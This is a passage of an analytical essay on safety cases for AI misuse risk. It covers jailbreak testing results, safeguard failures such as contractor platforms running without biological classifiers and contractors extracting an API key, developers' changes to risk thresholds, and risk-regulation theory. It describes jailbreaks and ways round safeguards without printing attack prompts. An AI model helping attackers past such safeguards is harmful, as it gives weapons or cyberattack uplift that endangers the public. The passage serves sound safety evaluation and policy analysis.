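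This argument doesn't work for fast attacks. The uplift model assumes that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks, but the criminals who took over a company's cloud systems with AI agents needed only about three hours. If an attack takes three days, one person could complete ten before a one-month deadline. The developer in the simulation is protected because the attack is slow, so safeguards against a fast attack have to work the first time. Clymer and colleagues leave fast attacks as an open question. Their method is therefore much better suited to assessing the risk of a novice making a biological weapon than the risk of most cybercrime.

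Companies can withdraw and repair a model within a month, at least when a government forces them to. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 went offline about a day after Amazon told US officials it had bypassed the model's safeguards. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return with a new classifier.

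A single deadline for every failure is crude, since some jailbreaks unlock one nearly harmless behaviour and others unlock a whole class of dangerous ones. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms the severity. A safety case could use a similar scale to set a different deadline for each level.

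### How well safeguards have held up

The best safeguards have improved quickly. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a known universal jailbreak that got answers about biological misuse from the first model, while an expert testing the second needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. But AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

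Seven hours is very little time in a six-month plot. Finding a universal jailbreak also delays an attacker only once, whereas the delay in the invented example is steady. Suppose a novice needs ten times as long as AISI's expert, or about two weeks of full-time work, and can then use the model freely. Someone who spends six months on the attack still gets five and a half months of unguarded help. The uplift is then 0.033, so the safeguards prevent less than a third of the 0.046 that the unguarded model would add. To do better, the developer has to keep finding and blocking jailbreaks, or banning the people who use them, so that attackers must repeatedly start again. AISI's seven-hour figure covers only the time needed to find a jailbreak, not how long the jailbreak would keep working.

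Developers combine several safeguards so that one failure matters less, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. As with separately written programs, the benefit is smaller if the safeguards tend to fail together.

The strength of safeguards varies widely between companies. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, testers might need 30 minutes to defeat the safeguards on one company's latest model and five hours on another's. More capable models aren't reliably better protected. In data from a public competition, AISI found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences.

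In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models with several hundred thousand automated prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker using the group's tools would need to spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and, according to the full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

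Even the $14,000 figure is less than half of what the novice in the 2025 example might have. It is a lower bound, so the true cost could be much higher, but the test doesn't show that the two stronger models are beyond a novice's budget. The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold, and it warns that a good result applies only to the attacks it tried. That warning was justified, since AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

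Outside testers can't always confirm that a fix has worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. This leaves a gap in the claim tree between the tested safeguards and those in use. OpenAI may well have made the safeguards stronger, but it has no independent evidence of how much.

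OpenAI has since reported a large improvement in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Path to Astra*). These rates don't measure how long the safeguards would delay an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight attempts would give an attacker a 51% chance of at least one success. The true figure could be much lower, because the test covers the model's own refusals and an attacker would also face monitoring and bans. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. This shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but the uplift model also needs an estimate of how long attackers would take to find new ones.

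### Models that anyone can download

The argument fails almost completely for open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards, and AISI reports that removing trained refusals takes few resources. The developer can't ban anyone, promise to correct a problem within a month, or claim that the safeguards will stay in place. In the invented example, the uplift returns to about 0.046, however well the safeguards performed in tests before release.

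GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, groups current practice into five kinds: filtering the training data, further training, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Monitoring and access control depend on the developer running the model, and users can undo much of the further training. For a model that others will run, the remaining safeguards are data filtering and the option of not releasing it if the evaluation goes badly. AISI sees early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective this can be. A developer that relied on filtering would be making an inability argument and would have to show that an attacker couldn't teach the model the missing material.

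A developer could also argue that better societal defences will limit the harm. But to match the effect of reducing the example's uplift from 0.046 to 0.008, those defences would have to cut the expected harm from every attack by 83%, whether or not the attacker used AI.

Once people can download an equally capable model without safeguards, the guarded model's marginal risk falls to zero, but the expected number of successful attacks reaches 0.048 a year, 24 times the number without AI.

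In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It argues that safeguards on the leading models are still worth having because they delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. In the example, keeping the uplift at 0.008 instead of 0.046 for four to eight months would prevent 0.013 to 0.025 expected successes. The delay could prevent more if hospitals, software maintainers and governments used it to strengthen their defences.

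## What have AI developers claimed in their own risk reports?

Clymer and colleagues wrote their argument for an imaginary company. The fullest argument from a real company is the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February 2026, the first under a new policy that requires such a report every three to six months. Anthropic assessed all its models together, including those it used only internally, for four kinds of catastrophic risk. Two involve deliberate misuse: making known chemical or biological weapons, and developing new ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that cyberattacks aren't on the list, even granting that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own.

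### The February argument

For known weapons, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- **Top claim:** Anthropic's models add very little to the risk of a catastrophe from known chemical or biological weapons.
  - The weaker models would add little even if attackers had full access to them. *Evidence: capability evaluations.*
  - The safeguards on the stronger models keep the risk low.
    - A novice would need the model's help for weeks or months. *Evidence: threat models drawn up with outside experts.*
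    - Universal jailbreaks that anyone can look up, and that leave the model's answers accurate, are rare. *Evidence: a bounty programme, outside testing, searches of the dark web.*
    - An attacker is unlikely to get lasting help in any other way. *Evidence: vetting of exempt users, security controls, judgement.*

Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". It applied the rating both to the risk its models add beyond that posed by other companies' models and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

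Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that attackers need weeks or months of help. The company expects a novice to ask dozens of questions as the work goes on, so a jailbreak that works only briefly, or makes the answers worse, would be of little use. It admits it can't be confident about this, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. In its own two-day planning trial, Claude Opus 4 greatly improved people's plans, but everyone who used it still made critical mistakes, which fits Anthropic's view that a novice would need repeated help. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation might solve.

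The evidence on jailbreaks comes mostly from people whom Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month, on average, had taken part since May 2025. They try to get past the classifiers on eight harmful biological questions. Contractors also search the deep and dark web for jailbreaks, partly to see whether anyone is paying more than the bounty. By February, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak that had worked since it strengthened its classifiers in May 2025. Its contractors had found none in private spaces either, but Anthropic concedes that they may not have gained access to the right ones.

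In 2025, Anthropic predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The actual rate turned out to be lower. The prediction wasn't very reassuring, because even one day in ten comes to about 18 days in six months, and a patient attacker could save up dozens of questions for those days.

Bounty hunters and outside testers found jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It gave no figures and set no deadline for future fixes, whereas the imaginary developer in the 2025 example promises to correct a problem within a month. Anthropic had also cut back a slower form of monitoring, which it had once proposed as a way to detect jailbreaks in use, because the results hadn't given it enough to act on. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that AISI is much better at finding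 new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. If so, a month with few or no reports from the bounty programme is weak evidence that few jailbreaks exist.

Anthropic considered seven other routes and redacted one of them. In the other six, an attacker finds a private jailbreak, buys one, exploits a user who is exempt from the classifiers, steals the model, uses a copy that someone else has stolen, or disguises the questions as harmless research. Anthropic called exploiting an exempt user unlikely but not implausible. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and Anthropic was willing to exempt any number of authorised US government users with security clearances.

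### The contractors without classifiers

Anthropic introduced these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not screen any exchanges on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had unscreened access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

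Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a novice attacker. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and also the logging, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

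To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

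Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have been useful for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is good evidence about the ordinary contractors. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, among whom a malicious person would have been hardest to spot because their job was to ask for dangerous information. Finding no misuse in the 30 transcripts checked, out of 378, is compatible at the usual 95% level with misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. The review also relies on Sonnet 5 to detect harmful questions that may have been disguised. The short conversations are reassuring only if Anthropic is right that attackers need months of help.

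Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". It also infers "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The inference is sound, because the checks that missed this gap for eleven months could have missed others. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right concern. If he heard that someone had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them without a jailbreak.

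### Which claim failed

The claim about other routes failed. A contractor didn't need a jailbreak, a stolen model or an approved exemption, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The episode doesn't show that public jailbreaks are common or that novices can manage with brief help.

To find the gap, someone had to list everyone who could reach the models and check which safeguards applied to each of them. Better evidence for the other claims wouldn't have revealed it. A larger bounty would have produced more jailbreaks, but the bounty hunters were attacking a version of the model with its classifiers on. Anthropic also regularly sent the same test prompts through its own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the classifiers blocked them everywhere. Those prompts presumably didn't carry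 the internal flag, so the classifiers would have worked normally on them.

In February, Anthropic had also said that it met its own recommended standard for known weapons. The standard calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's argument did not account for 50,000 people with unfiltered access, so it did not meet that standard, even if none of them did any harm.

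Another failure on the same platforms was closer to one that Anthropic had foreseen. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use the models, and used it for work outside their assignments. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and, after reviewing the logs, thinks the risk was low. In February, it had cited monitoring for leaked keys as a protection against the misuse of exemptions, but it learned of this problem from an outside tip.

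The August report did part of what a living safety case should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy ways in which the company's precautions have departed from those in the previous report. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have similar gaps that they haven't found or disclosed, so Anthropic's record could look worse because it published more.

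### New weapons and a new threshold

For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's February argument relied only on the claim that its models lacked the necessary capabilities. Anthropic rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty, and rated the risk from known weapons even lower. It had not extended its classifiers to every use that might help with a new weapon, partly because doing so could obstruct beneficial research.

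By August, Anthropic had made rough estimates of the danger, which Mowshowitz sets out. Each group that might develop such a weapon has a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the per-group figures would give for ten groups.

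Mowshowitz considers these figures too low. Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, so some groups may already have taken the first step. The figures are also not enough for a safety case, because they are estimates of how likely the catastrophe is, while the developer's claim is about uplift. The developer also needs to estimate how much its model changes each step.

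On 26 May, Anthropic (2026) also changed the threshold at which it would treat a model as dangerous in this way, though the change is sometimes linked to the August report.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | Significantly help attackers to make or obtain a new weapon and use it | Functionally substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier |
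| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much harm the weapon could do | Far more than COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19, or more |

To meet the new wording, a model must let the team do work, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says this better tracks the threat it is worried about. A model that summarises papers faster might significantly help an expert team without enabling it to develop a new weapon, so it makes some sense to ask about the main barrier instead.

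Two days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 with its *System Card* (2026). In a passage that ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces, Anthropic called the change a clarification and said its arguments that earlier models fell below the old threshold would also show that they fell below the new one. But that would be true of any higher threshold, and it leaves open the important question of whether a model could cross the old threshold and stay below the new one.

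A plausible example came within weeks. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but also that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That second judgment is close to the old definition of crossing the threshold.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and therefore a weakening of the policy. He also objects to the assumption that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* likewise describes the revision as raising the threshold. "Strictly" is a slight overstatement, because the July wording covers less destructive weapons than the February wording did. But the new threshold is probably harder to cross overall, because replacing a world-leading specialist is much more demanding than helping a team.

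Mowshowitz complains that companies relax their rules too readily, especially when a model awaiting release is close to a threshold, though he doesn't object to every change. If-then commitments are meant to make companies decide what to do before they have a product to delay. A safety case also needs objectives fixed in advance, because a developer that can redefine "safe enough" after seeing the test results can always meet it.

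Anthropic has promised that if a model crosses the new threshold, it will apply its current protections to a wider range of biological uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic used very strict biological classifiers for Mythos 5 anyway. This reduces the practical effect of moving the threshold and means that outsiders can't use the threshold to predict which safeguards a model will have.

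In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR agreed with the previous judgement, on Mythos 5.1, but found that it depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Such a small group might not give advance warning, because it may take too long to assess a model that improves quickly and is unlikely to cover every kind of expertise that an attacker might lack.

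### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI makes a separate argument about misuse for each model, in the system card that accompanies its release. Its argument for GPT-6 Astra is much like Anthropic's. It relies on safeguards to keep the model from helping with known biological weapons, and on the model's inability to help with new ones. Unlike Anthropic's Risk Reports, the system card also treats cyberattacks as a main category of danger. It relies on safeguards there because OpenAI has concluded that Astra reaches the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

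In the 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It commits to releasing a model with High capability only after the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but gives no numerical threshold for what is sufficient.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new framework applies to models OpenAI has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. It does not clearly cover a contractor's misuse of an unreleased model.

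OpenAI also called safety cases an aspiration in a September 2026 post. The post is about training models, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing a case that a released model's misuse risk is acceptably low.

Google DeepMind has used the term "safety case" more directly. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it committed to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, which gives earlier warning, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). DeepMind therefore has a procedure for judging safety cases, but outsiders can assess the reasoning only if the company publishes it.

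Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning, but its commitments are weaker than its reports might suggest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but does not unconditionally commit to doing so itself. It does unconditionally commit to maintaining its current level of protection against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic justifies this difference by arguing that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

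### How the documents compare with a safety case

The table applies the four parts described by Buhl and colleagues to what each company has put in writing about misuse.

| | Objectives | Arguments | Evidence | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February | No significant increase in the chance of catastrophe; no figure | Explicit for known weapons, but with a route missing | Detailed, with redactions | All models, but no cyberattacks and no contractor platforms |
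| Anthropic, August | The same, with rough odds for new weapons | Corrected, with a warning of unknown gaps | Adds the review of contractors' messages | Adds the contractor platforms |
| OpenAI | Severe harm defined, but not its acceptable probability | Made separately for each model | Detailed capability and safeguard tests | Mainly released models, including cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Capability levels that trigger a review | Left to a safety case for each model | Left to the same case | Models that reach a critical level |

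The two frameworks are policies, so they can't supply the evidence for a particular model. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a complete safety case. The error in the first report was easier to identify because Anthropic had listed the routes it was ruling out. If it had published only its test results and a list of safeguards, readers who learned about the contractors might not have been able to tell which part of the reasoning was wrong.

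The objective is the weakest part of all these documents. Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates "very low" risk from "low" or "medium". In February, Anthropic cited Righetti's study of bioterrorism as a sign that AI could materially raise the risk, but did not use the study's numbers to reach a rating. Someone might reasonably call an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year very low, but it is 10,000 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative case.

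## Does cost-benefit weighing work for rare catastrophes?

Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people by 1 in 10,000. It would save 1,000 lives a year on average, worth £2 billion at a round £2 million per life. HSE's calculation for the chemical plant took the same form, but engineers have seen many chemical explosions, while nobody has records of attacks on this scale. If the estimated cut in probability is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the measure could be worth as little as £20 million a year or as much as £200 billion.

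| True cut in the yearly chance | Yearly benefit | Highest compulsory cost with a disproportion factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | £20 million | £200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2 billion | £20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | £200 billion | £2 trillion |

The disproportion factor can't correct for an error this large. Without the factor, whether to adopt a measure depends on the true probability if the measure costs between £20 million and £200 billion. With the factor, that range becomes £200 million to £2 trillion, which is higher but no narrower. The factor also allows only for estimates that are too low. An operator that trusted the middle estimate would spend up to £20 billion. That is a tenth of the true benefit if the estimate is 100 times too low, and 1,000 times the true benefit if it is 100 times too high.

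An analyst could average over the possibilities instead. If there is a 99% chance that the measure is worth £2 billion and a 1% chance that it is worth £200 billion, the average is about £4 billion. Half of that comes from a possibility that the analyst thinks is almost certainly false. If the 1% should have been 5%, the average is about £12 billion. The analyst can still calculate an average, but it depends mostly on the small probability, which is the number they know least about.

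*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the *Challenger* space shuttle and AI, defends the use of such rough numbers. Decision-makers often have to take contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to make the estimate, but the £2 billion figure is still less reliable than the figure for a pressure-relief valve.

### Limits on accidents with many deaths

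Regulators can avoid putting a price on a disaster by limiting how often it may happen. They use a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) proposes that the risk from a single major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

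The criterion comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the danger was just tolerable. The criterion therefore reflects a political judgement about one place. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

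To cover accidents of other sizes, a regulator can draw a straight line through the known point on a chart with logarithmic scales. For HSE's point, the limit would be:

> F(N) = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)^γ

γ (gamma) sets how steeply the limit falls as the death toll rises. If γ is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If γ is 2, it must be 100 times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | Yearly limit if γ = 1 | Yearly limit if γ = 2 |
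| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 million or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 trillion |

The figures in the last row extrapolate from a judgement about Canvey Island to a disaster 200,000 times as large, and HSE never proposed them. The choice of γ hardly affects the limit near 50 deaths, but at 10 million deaths it changes the limit by a factor of 200,000.

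Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that judging a site by its FN-curve is inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, under the limit with γ = 1, an accident that kills 1,000 people may happen at most once in 100,000 years. A plant fails if its only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and happens once in 90,000 years. A second plant passes if it has accidents that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, each exactly as often as the line allows, even though it kills two and a half times as many people on average. The first plant fails because of one point on its curve, however safe it is everywhere else. Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators minimise the average harm from accidents, with each accident weighted by how bad society considers it.

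### Is one disaster worse than a thousand single deaths?

How much weight to give catastrophes relative to smaller accidents is disputed. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as being as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Someone who prefers the separate accidents is averse to catastrophe, and many regulators have assumed that the public feels this way.

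Most of the evidence suggests that people are not especially averse to large disasters. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. People preferred the option with the larger possible disaster in 13 of them and avoided it in three, and the other three were mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

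These answers depend on how the question is asked. People tend to gamble when a choice is described in terms of deaths and to choose the safer option when it is described in terms of lives saved. The type of hazard also seems to matter, since one study found aversion to nuclear catastrophes and another found the opposite for road accidents.

Some people may also have been choosing what seemed fair. In one experiment, 53 people imagined sharing a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while giving half the islanders larger doses would leave them with a 5% chance and the others with 15%. Both plans lead to ten deaths on average, but equal doses make a very high death toll slightly more likely. All but one person chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that avoiding catastrophe can conflict with sharing risk fairly, so a regulator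 may have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

The disagreement greatly affects the estimated harm. Suppose the harm done by an accident grows as N^γ, where N is the number of deaths. If γ is 1.2, one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as about 4,000 separate deaths. If γ is 0.84, which one study estimated from choices about road accidents, the same accident is as bad as about 330.

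Most of these studies concerned fewer than 1,000 lives, so they provide little evidence about an attack that kills 10 million. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose argument Rheinberger and Treich discuss, thinks that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times worse than losing 200. This is plausible, because a country that loses most of its population may also lose its hospitals, farms and government. A calculation that only multiplies deaths by £2 million leaves out this harm to the survivors.

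### The chance that the argument is wrong

When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, the figure holds only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the total risk as:

> P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

*X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. The expert has estimated only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the disaster would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

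> P(X) = (1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

The risk is about 1,000 times higher than the expert claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Even then, the total risk would be one in a million if the chance of a mistake and its consequences were the same as in the example.

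A 1 in 1,000 chance that a risk assessment is seriously flawed is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know that a mistake could kill someone. A risk assessment's theory, model and calculations must also all be good enough. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the assessment has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

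When the claimed risk is one in a billion, the extra uncertainty is more likely to raise it than to lower it, because nearly any other value is higher. The correction matters much less for common risks. For instance, it might change a 10% risk to 10.001%.

If a second, independent argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. As with the two generators, the benefit is much smaller if both arguments share a mistaken assumption.

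The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. An operator might claim a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is ONR's lower figure for accidents that kill 100 or more people, using an argument that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. To support that claim, the operator would need some other reason to think that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 even if the argument is wrong. A nuclear operator might point to the containment building or the small number of people living nearby. Without such a reason, the operator can't support the claim with one argument, however good the calculation.

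Eliminating a one in a billion yearly chance of killing 10 million people is worth £20,000 a year, and eliminating a one in a million chance is worth £20 million. But the larger sum is worth spending only on a measure that would still work if the argument were wrong. An extra safeguard designed around the same mistaken model might be useless in the cases that justify its cost.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

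The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more radical doubt about cost-benefit analysis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that very unlikely worst cases can completely dominate the result.

The argument depends on the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls at least exponentially in a thin-tailed distribution and more slowly in a fat-tailed one. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Data about ordinary outcomes would hardly distinguish the two, but the chance of at least 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 with the thin tail and about 1 in 60 with the fat one.

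Weitzman's result, which he called the dismal theorem, needs three assumptions:

- **Nobody knows how widely outcomes vary.** Analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Even if the outcomes follow a thin-tailed normal distribution, allowing for doubt about its spread produces a fat-tailed one. More data makes the tail less fat, but no finite amount makes it thin.
- **Nothing known in advance limits the damage.** The disaster could reduce people's consumption to almost nothing.
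- **Money becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer.** Economists often assume that the value of an extra pound is proportional to C^(−η), where *C* is consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra pound worth four times as much to them.

As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra pound then rises faster than the probability falls. Its average value is therefore infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the risk even slightly. Instead of recommending that, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, which makes the average value finite, and showed that this value grows without limit as the minimum approaches zero.

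Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the assumptions are too strong. If an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, they imply that the world should pay however small the chance of a collision. He also argued that a fat tail isn't enough, because it must be very fat compared with people's aversion to risk. In his simplified version, the average value of an extra pound is infinite only if:

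> η ≥ 1 + k

A higher *k* means a thinner tail. Nordhaus estimated *k* from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and used a value of about 3. People would then need an η of at least 4, but economists usually assume 2 or 3. His data are reasonable evidence about wars and depressions in single countries, but we can't learn much about the likelihood of a global collapse from a period without one.

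Nordhaus's other objection is more useful for safety decisions. The theorem concerns the size of the danger, not what anyone could do about it. If no defence could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they would cause is no reason to spend more on stopping small ones.

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but denied that an extra pound could be infinitely valuable. Its value might stop rising at some multiple of what people would pay to save a life. In his example, warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of its present level, and η is 2. For that example, the table gives the average future value of an extra pound under different limits, where a pound is worth 1 without warming.

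| The value stops rising once consumption has fallen by | Thin tail | Fat tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

The first row illustrates Pindyck's more surprising claim, that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. But the rest of the table supports Weitzman's warning that removing the infinity would leave a large number that depended on an arbitrary limit. With the fat tail, moving the limit from a 91% loss to a 99.9% loss makes the answer 23 times as large, and nobody has good evidence for either limit. Weitzman (2011) said that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

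The infinite result doesn't arise if analysts value each death at £2 million, because an attack can't kill more than about eight billion people. But the average number of deaths can still depend mostly on the worst few outcomes, and an analyst who leaves them out for lack of data in effect gives them a probability of zero.

Taking tiny probabilities of catastrophe seriously can lead to a mistake philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which anyone could block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this isn't relevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection only if there is some evidence for those probabilities, since someone can make up a high probability as easily as a large disaster.

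### Future generations and decisions that can't be undone

Discounting has a large effect when harm is far in the future. At 3.5% a year, a death in 200 years counts for about a thousandth of a death today, while at 1.5% it counts for about a twentieth. Economists have therefore argued at length about the right rate for climate change. Weitzman thought that uncertainty about the worst outcomes could matter more than the choice of rate. Discounting matters much less for an attack that might happen within ten years, because the same rates reduce the value of a death in ten years' time by 29% and 14%.

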